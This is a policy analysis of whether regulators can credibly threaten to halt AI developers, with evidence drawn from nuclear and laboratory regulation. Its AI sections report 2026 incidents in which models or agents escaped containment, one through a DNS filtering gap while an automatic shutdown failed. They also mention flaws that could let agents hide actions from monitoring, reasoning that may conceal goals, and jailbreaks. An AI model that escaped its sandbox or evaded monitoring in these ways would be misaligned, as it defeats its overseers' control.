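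Reputation helps much less against the sole supplier. There are no similar companies to deter, so the regulator gains only from that supplier's better behaviour in future. If this were worth $30 million, the benefit of a full stop would rise from $50 million to $80 million, still far below the $500 million cost. Reputation can even work against the regulator, because a supplier that has won one confrontation will expect to win the next.

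Officials also differ in how much they care about the future. A director who expects to leave within a year bears all the political trouble of a shutdown and sees little of the benefit. A licence condition can address this by requiring the plant to stop when a specified event occurs, so that the official has no decision to defend. But somebody must still establish that the event has occurred, which was the difficulty with the suspected leak at Davis-Besse.

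### What the statistics show

The best evidence that regulators' reputations matter comes from paper mills. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills, which had to file monthly reports on their discharges into rivers and lakes. Between 1988 and 1996, the mills committed 423 violations and received 24 fines averaging $48,000. Fines therefore averaged about $2,700 per violation, which illustrates Harrington's puzzle well.

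The two economists estimated how a fine changed each mill's monthly chance of a violation, allowing for differences in season, size, state and how often regulators usually inspected or fined that mill. In the year after a fine, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. The fined mill improved only slightly more than other mills in the state, and the difference was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the effect came from mills learning that the regulator was willing to issue fines.

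Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. If the same were true of nuclear licensees, the NRC's many notices without a fine would do little to deter others. The comparison is imperfect, because a serious finding at a reactor also brings extra inspections. This result is more worrying for FSAP, which keeps the names of suspended laboratories secret, so other laboratories know almost nothing about these cases and can hardly learn from them.

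The effect of a fine also faded quickly, with the reduction due to reputation falling from about 64% in the first year to 27% in the second. Reactor owners may remember a shutdown for much longer than mill owners remember a $48,000 fine, but the NRC has apparently not ordered a running reactor to close since 1987, and few of today's plant managers can have been managers then.

The size of the effect is uncertain for several reasons. Only a little over 2% of mills committed violations in an average month, and the estimate depends on just 24 fines. Regulators may fine mills after unusually bad spells, when violations would have fallen anyway. The mills also reported their own discharges. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present, but that comparison would not detect a mill that complied only during visits. Kang and Silveira, who studied regulators'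 discretion in setting penalties, point out that researchers doing this kind of work do not observe which violation led to which enforcement action.

For reactors, the closest equivalent is Feinstein (1989), *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, which used data from more than a thousand NRC inspections to model how often plants broke the rules. Inspectors miss some violations, so plants with different numbers of violations can have the same record. An inspector who finds 40% of ten violations and one who finds 80% of five both record four. Feinstein's models account for missed violations and for those that persist from one inspection to the next, and they let the detection rate vary.

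His results are about who breaks the rules and who notices, not whether the fear of a shutdown deters anyone. But they are a reason not to treat the NRC's count of violations as the number that occurred. GAO reported that the agency found 12,170 safety violations between fiscal years 1981 and 1986, about 2,000 a year, and that total doesn't show how many the agency missed.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) comes closer to testing whether owners respond to the cost of an outage. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of America's reactors to independent companies that had to sell their electricity in competitive markets. The study compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those that were not sold. This difference-in-differences method removes trends that affected all reactors, such as better technology. The reactors that were sold became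 safer and generated more electricity, although some politicians had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to raise profits.

Her article for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, reports more cautiously that safety did not decline and may have improved. The explanation is that an owner in a competitive market loses revenue whenever its plant stops, so its managers have good reason to avoid incidents. Under the old system, customers often covered part of the cost.

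This is evidence that owners fear outages, but the study can't separate their fear of shutdowns ordered by the NRC from their fear of equipment failures. Utilities also didn't choose at random which plants to sell, and the buyers may have picked those that were easiest to improve. An owner that loses money whenever its plant stops also has more reason to put off an inspection that requires a shutdown. Hausman noted in 2014 that reactors were ageing and that some might have trouble making a profit in the longer run, which could strengthen the temptation to delay inspections.

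### Why a low count is ambiguous

Two groups of a hundred licensees could each have one shutdown a year even if one group committed fifty times as many serious violations. In the first group, everyone fears the regulator and only one licensee a year commits a serious violation, which the regulator always finds and punishes by closing the plant. In the second, fifty licensees a year commit serious violations, the regulator finds five of them, and it is willing to close only one.

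A regulator could distinguish them by thoroughly inspecting ten licensees chosen at random. It would probably find no serious violations in the first group and about five in the second. The inspections would have to be unannounced, and the inspectors would need to feel free to report what they saw. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a watchdog group highly critical of the NRC, cites a 1993 inspector general's report in which NRC inspectors said they were dissuaded from finding violations.

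The rise in reactor violations after the pandemic and the results of FSAP's few surprise renewal inspections both suggest that inspectors miss some violations, but the agencies' existing records don't show how many serious ones they miss.

The response to a serious problem is another test of whether a regulator's shutdown threat is credible. If it is, the regulator should close the plant, or the owner should close it first, soon after the regulator raises concerns. Long delays and repeated deadlines would suggest that the threat is weak. Researchers could also check whether other licensees improve after one loses its permission to operate, as the paper mills did after another mill was fined. Any such estimate would be rough because there have been so few shutdowns.

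Fines are a poor substitute for these tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Nation's Nuclear Power Plants Average a Fine a Week in Safety Penalties* (1991) reported that reactors had paid $18.5 million in fines since 1987. Officials said that plants had become safer over the previous decade, yet the number of violations that led to fines had stayed about the same. Reactor owners now go whole years without a fine, but the NRC has since changed its penalty system, so the drop is also a poor guide to safety.

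The best measures are events that inspectors do not have to discover, such as emergency reactor shutdowns, failures of safety equipment and infections among laboratory workers. They are especially useful now that the NRC is cutting its inspections. If fear of the agency has been keeping plants safe, such events should become more common as that fear fades, even while recorded violations fall.

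## Powers to fine or stop AI developers, and their use so far

No AI developer in the United States or the European Union needs a licence to train or release a general-purpose model, so regulators have no licence to suspend. The EU can fine developers and take a model off its market. California can only fine them, and New York will be able to fine them from January 2027. When governments have cut off an AI service, they have usually acted over privacy or a contract. The clearest stops for safety reasons so far are two pauses that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, imposed on itself in 2026.

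### The European Commission

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models. Only the European Commission can enforce those rules, through its AI Office, while national authorities handle most other breaches of the Act, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models already on sale when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

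The European Commission can start by asking a developer for documents. It can then test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code, as its *Article 92* explains. If the results are worrying, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk.

The strongest power belongs to the European Commission, which can request under Article 93 of the EU AI Act that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Such a measure need only be "necessary and appropriate", whereas the Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk only after an evaluation has given rise to serious and substantiated concern. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers there legally binding, which is similar to the NRC's confirmatory order.

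A developer that ignores a request, withholds documents, refuses access to its model or breaches the rules themselves can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Banned uses of AI, such as social scoring, carry a separate ceiling of 7% or €35 million. For a large company, 3% of turnover is about 11 days of revenue, whereas the NRC's maximum daily fine is worth about nine hours of one reactor's electricity sales.

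The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or withdrawn a model under these powers, which were only four months old in December 2026. The powers also have a large gap, because the Act excludes models that a company uses only for research and has not yet put on the market. The Commission therefore could not withdraw an unreleased model that escaped from its developer's test environment, as happened at OpenAI twice in 2026.

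### American laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks these rules for up to $1 million per violation. The law does not let any official order a developer to stop training or withdraw a model.

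New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have allowed penalties of up to $30 million and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to cut the penalties and remove the ban.

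These are small sums for the companies concerned. A developer with, for example, $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. In purely financial terms, paying would cost a developer less than delaying a major release by a day. The laws may still have some force, because a public lawsuit over safety would embarrass a company that sells to banks and hospitals.

Congress has apparently passed no law that lets a federal agency license AI developers or shut them down. The Federal Trade Commission has come closest to a stop order, under consumer protection law. Its 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid barred the company for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. However, Rite Aid was a user of AI rather than a developer, and the case concerned false accusations of shoplifting.

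The White House has mostly opposed restrictions on AI developers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that he told reporters in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But in August *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Representative Lieu, 2026) reported that some lawmakers in Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, after security incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

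### The missing steps

The table compares these powers with those of the two American licensing regimes.

| Power | NRC | FSAP | European Commission | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect or test | Yes | Yes | Yes, including source code | No, relies on reports | No, relies on reports |
| Fine | Up to $372,240 per violation per day | Only by referral | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation, by lawsuit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, by lawsuit |
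| Agreed repairs | Confirmatory order | Corrective action plan | Binding commitments | None | None |
| Limited stop | Order to stop one activity | Immediate action | Restriction of a model | None | None |
| Full stop | Shutdown order | Suspension | Withdrawal or recall from the EU market | None | None |
| Loss of licence | Revocation | Revocation | No licence exists | No licence exists | No licence exists |

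The two states can impose only fines, so they cannot escalate to harsher penalties as Braithwaite's pyramid requires, and a developer that pays the fine can carry on.

The Commission can take nearly every enforcement step except the last, but because developers do not need a licence, it has to act to stop them. A reactor owner needs the NRC's permission before starting, whereas a developer can put a model on the EU market first. The Commission must then build a case for removing the model, by which time customers may depend on it. The Commission also lacks the NRC's power to keep a stopped plant from restarting, because a developer that pauses its own training can resume without anyone's consent.

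### Proposals for a licence that could be withdrawn

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known licensing proposal in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and let it revoke licences. Congress never created the agency. Two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a company could release a model would be disastrous.

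Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that heard Altman in 2023. That September they published a framework for a law under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. To hold a licence, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. The framework was an outline and did not become law.

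Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, drops the word "licence" but would have a similar effect. Developers could not release an advanced system unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

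Unlike a single fine, a daily fine gives a company a reason to stop sooner. But $1 million is under 2% of a day's revenue for the company in the earlier example, which makes $20 billion a year. Since the bill sets a minimum fine but no maximum, its deterrent effect would depend on how far above $1 million the government was willing to go.

By late 2026 OpenAI had moved back towards mandatory checks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores.) The company eventually aims to produce safety cases, which are full arguments from evidence that an activity is acceptably safe, but it acknowledged that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power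 would be hard.

In December OpenAI proposed that all developers should have to show that their safeguards were adequate before their models passed agreed thresholds. The proposal did not specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A regulator would need to rely on those details to withhold permission.

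### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which lets regulators impose a temporary limit without waiting for a full investigation. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. A data leak ten days earlier had also exposed some users' details.

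OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. The authority listed what the company had to change, and the service returned on 28 April, after four weeks. OpenAI had added clearer notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and a question about users' age. As with FSAP's sanctions, the fine was far slower than the stop. The authority fined the company €15 million in December 2024, more than a year and a half after the service reopened, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

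The same authority acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on 30 January 2025. It had asked what data DeepSeek's chatbot collected and where the company stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority found the answer wholly inadequate and ordered an immediate, indefinite limit on the processing of Italian users' data. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

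The two cases differ mainly in how much each company wanted to return. OpenAI negotiated because it had customers to win back in Europe, while DeepSeek had less reason to do so. The order against DeepSeek also could not stop people from running models they had already downloaded. A safety regulator trying to recall a downloadable model would have the same difficulty.

Both orders show that a regulator can cut off a popular AI service within a day. They are weaker evidence about safety enforcement, because the authority was protecting personal data and did not have to decide whether a model was dangerous. ChatGPT was also only four months old when Italians lost access, and few businesses or public services relied on it.

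### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, began over a contract. Anthropic did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose and gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree.

Anthropic refused. That day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously applied to suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. The designation went further than a refusal to buy because it also restricted how military contractors could use Claude.

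Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws with different routes for appeal. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's directive and one of the designations. She found that the government was probably punishing the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Anthropic could therefore keep working with civilian agencies but remained shut out of new Pentagon contracts. Neither ruling settled whether the designations were lawful.

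Anthropic lost its government customers for keeping restrictions on its model, whereas a safety regulator would have objected to too few restrictions. No official had found that Claude was unsafe to sell, and private customers outside defence could go on using it. The dispute shows that the US government is willing to hurt a leading AI company financially. It also shows how quickly the company can get a judge to examine the government's motives. A regulator with a well-documented safety case would have less reason to fear that scrutiny.

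### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026, during a test of its hacking skills, an OpenAI research model got past the controls that should have kept it offline and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the halted work task by task to decide what could safely resume.

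OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed that the company had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The second reason for the slowdown was Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework.

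Since 2025 those rules had committed OpenAI to halt development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company let some of Astra's training and testing continue under its strictest security controls and kept the rest paused. That may have satisfied the commitment, but only OpenAI judged whether it did. OpenAI was also rewriting the rules at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra.

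California's law allows the state to fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, but the developer can amend that framework if it publishes its reasons. A reactor owner would need the NRC's approval to change its licence.

### The second pause, in September

On 20 September, during a training task that involved searching for information, an OpenAI agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. It used the gap to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

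OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) set out the company's safeguards after the pause. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarised that document and dated the pause from 20 September, the day of the escape. The public heard about it five days later. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reported that ChatGPT and the service other companies use to build on OpenAI's models ran normally throughout.

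OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It blocked the DNS route at two independent layers, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI fixed the flaws in its defences and restarted training. OpenAI did not resume the run in which the escape happened, but planned a new one with more work on the model's behaviour.

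OpenAI decided for itself that these tests were enough, and no official had to approve the restart. An internal safety group can review such decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The committee has some independent standing because, when OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured commitments about its role, including its power to halt a release. Earlier in the year, two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but as of late October they had not verified the fixes.

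### From a voluntary pause to a compelled one

If a government ordered OpenAI to stop training, the technical part would now be easy. After the September failure, the company described a central system, the "Control Room", that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works at the level of the computing infrastructure, so researchers do not each have to build a stop function into their programs. The delay comes from the way the system stores permissions, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

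The pauses also show that a developer can lose some research time without collapsing. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. It gave no figure for the pauses. Eleven days is a short stop by nuclear standards, though. Maine Yankee's 1979 shutdown, one of the shorter ones that year, lasted ten weeks.

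Neither pause tested what would happen if customers lost access. OpenAI stopped research but kept selling, which is more like closing one laboratory on a campus than shutting down a reactor. A stop of this kind is useful to a regulator because much of the danger in 2026 came from unreleased models, and halting training would leave hospitals and banks with the service they already had. A regulator might also limit a company's growth without cutting off existing customers, by ordering it to stop taking new subscribers for safety reasons. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily closed its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to new subscribers in September because it was short of computing power.

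A regulator would find it harder to learn of an incident in time. OpenAI knew of the September escape within minutes because it was watching its own models. Outsiders depend on the company to tell them, and it has sometimes been slow to do so. In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website with health insurance statistics, and TechSpot reported that the authorities were not notified until September. A developer would have more reason to delay a report that could lead to a compulsory shutdown, just as a laboratory may hesitate to report an accident to FSAP. The NRC and FSAP partly solve this problem by sending inspectors, but the American AI laws do not provide for inspectors.

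A regulator would also have to judge when training could restart, using evidence that is hard to interpret. No one can test whether a model will try to escape again the way an inspector can measure whether a pipe is strong enough to survive an earthquake. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on models' written reasoning, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out that research, including some by Anthropic, has found that such reasoning does not always reveal a model's real goals. OpenAI said it had designed its training to make concealment less likely.

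Anthropic said in August that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). 北京商报 reported that Anthropic later paused non-essential training after finding that its models had escaped from outside test environments three times. Each company chose the scope of its own pause. A compulsory pause would have to bind companies that thought it unnecessary.

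Altman told his staff in September that he was interested in a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though agreement might be difficult. Competition law is one obstacle. He had backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development, and TechSpot reported that this had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A government order would avoid that problem and keep a cautious company from losing ground to its competitors. Some developers might therefore welcome a compulsory pause that applied to everyone but fight one aimed at them alone.

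## Whether a shutdown threat to a central AI developer could be believed

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to switch off its two most powerful models, three days after their release. Anthropic is commercially central, meaning that shutting it down suddenly would disrupt many customers, investors or government users. Fortune (2026) reported that investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. The order shows that the government will stop part of such a company's business. It is weaker evidence that the government would stop all of it, because customers had barely started using the new models and the older ones kept running.

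### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. On the evening of 12 June, the government barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users.

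The government had apparently first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Most reactor owners shut down at that stage, before the NRC has to issue an order. A senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

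Anthropic thought the danger was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, weaker models found the same software flaws that Fable had found for the Amazon researchers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the order was justified.

The government lifted its controls in stages, as CDC had done with the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune), more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the rest on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier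 access to future models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for research.

The directive's legal basis was probably the 2018 export control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. A developer that needs no licence to release a model can therefore suddenly need one to let foreigners use it.

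This makes the threat of a partial stop believable, but a secret order is a poor deterrent. Other developers could see that Anthropic had lost its best models for 19 days, but not how to avoid the same treatment. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). That suggests the government was worried about more than one company, though critics suspected it of singling out Anthropic because of an earlier dispute between the two over military use.

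### Dependence on one developer

Sceptics of a full shutdown argue that too many people need the service. A quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). These figures count use of any developer's AI, and a business that drafts emails with AI depends on it far less than one whose customer service runs on it.

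The military is a harder test because Claude was already widely embedded in military and national security systems when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic (Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)). The government dropped the company anyway, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed six months for the handover to another provider (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026)). By June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of the transition, and its technology chief, Emil Michael, reported minimal disruption, according to MeriTalk. Michael had helped lead the fight with Anthropic, so he had reason to play down the disruption.

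The Pentagon could replace Claude in months, but an emergency stop would give it only hours to do so. Days before he labelled Anthropic a risk, Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply its technology. Officials who think they might have to force a company to keep working are unlikely to let a safety regulator close it without warning.

### Investment and the fear of a crash

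The AI build-out supports jobs outside the industry. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend (*Goldman crunches the layoff math*). A shutdown that frightened investors could therefore eliminate jobs far beyond the developer itself. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, warns in *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026) that companies are paying for the build-out with opaque debt, and that a downturn in the industry could destabilise the economy.

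Schiff wants Congress to rule out a rescue, as does the Revolving Door Project in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026). Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to resist the industry's demands in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. Promising not to bail out a company does little to make a regulator's shutdown threat credible. A politician can sincerely refuse to save a company that runs out of money and still be horrified if an official causes its collapse. People who expect a crash to be terrible have more reason to avoid causing one.

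Some proposals for public support would make a shutdown harder. *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter from The People United, alleges that OpenAI's finance chief urged a federal "backstop" for data-centre debt and that the company offered the government a multibillion-dollar stake in itself. If the government accepted the stake, it would lose money whenever it stopped OpenAI's work. Public ownership would give one more group of officials a reason to object to a shutdown, but it would not necessarily prevent one. France closed four reactors at a mostly state-owned company.

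A full shutdown would probably alarm markets more than its direct effects justify, because investors would wonder which company was next. A shutdown with a stated reason and a clear route to reopening would alarm them less. The June order had neither at first, but Anthropic, which had confidentially filed to go public shortly before the order, was still pursuing the listing when the order ended.

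### Competitors abroad

Another objection is that a shutdown would send business to foreign developers without removing the danger. Anthropic's tests after the June order support the claim that the danger would remain. One of the models that matched Fable's reported behaviour was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and an American regulator can't switch that model off.

But Washington stopped Fable and Mythos because it feared what foreigners might do with them. When officials think an adversary could misuse or steal a model, competition with China is a reason to stop it. The objection is more persuasive against stopping a training run, which could reduce the United States' lead. Even then, a two-week pause is a small loss unless the competitor is only weeks behind.

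### Who could overrule the regulator

The June order came from the administration itself, so nobody above the Commerce Department objected. An independent regulator that stopped a company the president wanted to protect would be in a much weaker position. Linda Keen lost the presidency of Canada's nuclear commission after a dispute with ministers over an isotope reactor. President Trump has removed an NRC commissioner without publicly alleging misconduct.

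Courts have given AI companies less protection from the government than they might hope. In April, an appeals court let one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic stand, describing the harm as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one private company (longform.social's *US court refuses to stay Pentagon’s ‘supply-chain risk’ blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). In September, the same court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon because the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop the model from doing military work (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

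Anthropic won its other case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the first designation as unlawful retaliation. She also ruled against eight other agencies, including the NRC, that had ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products. A week later the Pentagon said the company was still a supply-chain risk (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026)), because the other designation, which Lin's ruling didn't cover, remained in effect.

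Lin took six months to reach a final judgment, and the June stop was over in under three weeks. A government can therefore impose a short stop before a court decides whether it is legal. A shutdown threat is believable when the White House backs it and doubtful when a regulator acts alone. This is a poor basis for safety enforcement, because companies would focus more on the president's mood than on their own compliance.

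### How easily customers could switch

The best argument that a shutdown threat would be credible is that the leading models are close substitutes. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models scored about the same on its capabilities index. Software developers also paid the same price for their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Improvado, a marketing-software company. Many customers already use several suppliers. DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* cites a survey by the investment firm a16z in which 81% of enterprises used three or more model families.

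On this evidence, AI looks more like electricity than like medical isotopes. But a company with three suppliers may use each for different work, and moving that work takes time. After the June order, the technology advisory firm Gartner told customers not to rely on automatic switching to another model, and recommended pausing any work that could not tolerate lower quality or changed safety behaviour. At the Pentagon, the people with the most customised uses of Claude faced the greatest difficulty. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a researcher who worried that staff would check for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

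The June suspension didn't test any of this. Most businesses had not yet built the new models into their products, so Forrester's *Total Recall* described substantial harm to them as unlikely. It warned that the next suspension might come later in a model's life.

Computing capacity also limits how many of a stopped developer's customers its competitors could take on. Suppose three developers each serve a third of the market and use 80% of their computers. If one stops, the other two have room for only half of its customers. OpenAI's own shortage of computing power in September 2026 suggests that spare capacity may be even scarcer. Some of the gap could close quickly. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and if it were shut down, those companies could rent the idle machines to its competitors.

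Customers also can't switch to a safe competitor if every developer has the same fault, so substitutes make it easier to stop one company but don't make a threat against the whole industry more credible. A regulator might discover, for example, that a common training method made models deceptive. Anthropic believes that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a safeguard), and warned that applying the government's standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

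Competing models can make stopping one company pointless. If the danger is misuse, a hacker who loses access to Fable can switch to an equally capable model as easily as an honest customer can. If the danger is that one company's agents keep escaping from its test environment, halting that company's work removes the danger, whatever its competitors sell. The case for a halt is therefore strongest when customers can switch to another company's model and the danger comes only from the company being halted.

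### What a regulator could stop

A regulator can shut down part of a company rather than all of it. The table applies the credibility condition by weighing the expected harm averted against the public and political downsides. The judgements are rough and assume that the danger is serious but an accident is unlikely in any given month.

| What stops | Who is hurt first | How soon | Is the threat believable? |
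|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | The developer, then customers waiting for the next model | At once for the developer, after months for customers | Yes, for a pause of weeks |
| Internal use of a new model | The developer's researchers and engineers | Within hours | Yes, if the regulator knows about the model |
| A new release | Customers planning to upgrade, and investors | Days to weeks | Yes, especially before launch |
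| One risky capability | Specialist users, such as security teams | At once | Yes, if the developer can block it separately |
| The whole deployed service | Businesses, public bodies and individuals | Within minutes | Only if the danger is extreme |

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 fall in the first two rows. The June order is closest to the third row, although it came three days after launch rather than before it. That was still early enough to spare most businesses.

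The regulator also knows least about the cases in the first two rows. Customers notice immediately when a service stops, but only the developer can see that a training run has restarted or that its engineers are using an unreleased model. To make a believable threat in these cases, the regulator needs inspectors, or at least access to the company's records of its computer use.

### A worked example

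In an example with invented figures, a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue. A fault in its main model creates a 1 in 500 chance that, within 30 days, somebody will use the model for a cyberattack costing $100 billion. The expected harm is $200 million.

Customers would normally spend $1.64 billion in those 30 days. If 60% of that spending can move to a competitor at an extra cost of 10%, switching costs customers $99 million. The remaining 40% can't move in time. If those customers get $2 of value for each dollar they pay, they lose $1 net for each dollar they don't spend, or $658 million. A full shutdown would then cost the public about $756 million. Adding a political cost of $200 million brings the total to $956 million, nearly five times the expected harm, so the regulator backs down.

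Easier switching helps but doesn't reverse the result. If 90% of the spending could move, the public would lose $312 million and the total would be $512 million. In the original case, the chance of an attack would have to reach about 1 in 105 before the regulator would act.

Now suppose the developer can block only hacking tasks, which removes 80% of the danger and affects 5% of customers' spending. This averts $160 million in harm. Even if none of the affected customers can switch, the public loses $82 million. Adding a political cost of $20 million brings the total to $102 million, which is less than the averted harm, so the regulator acts.

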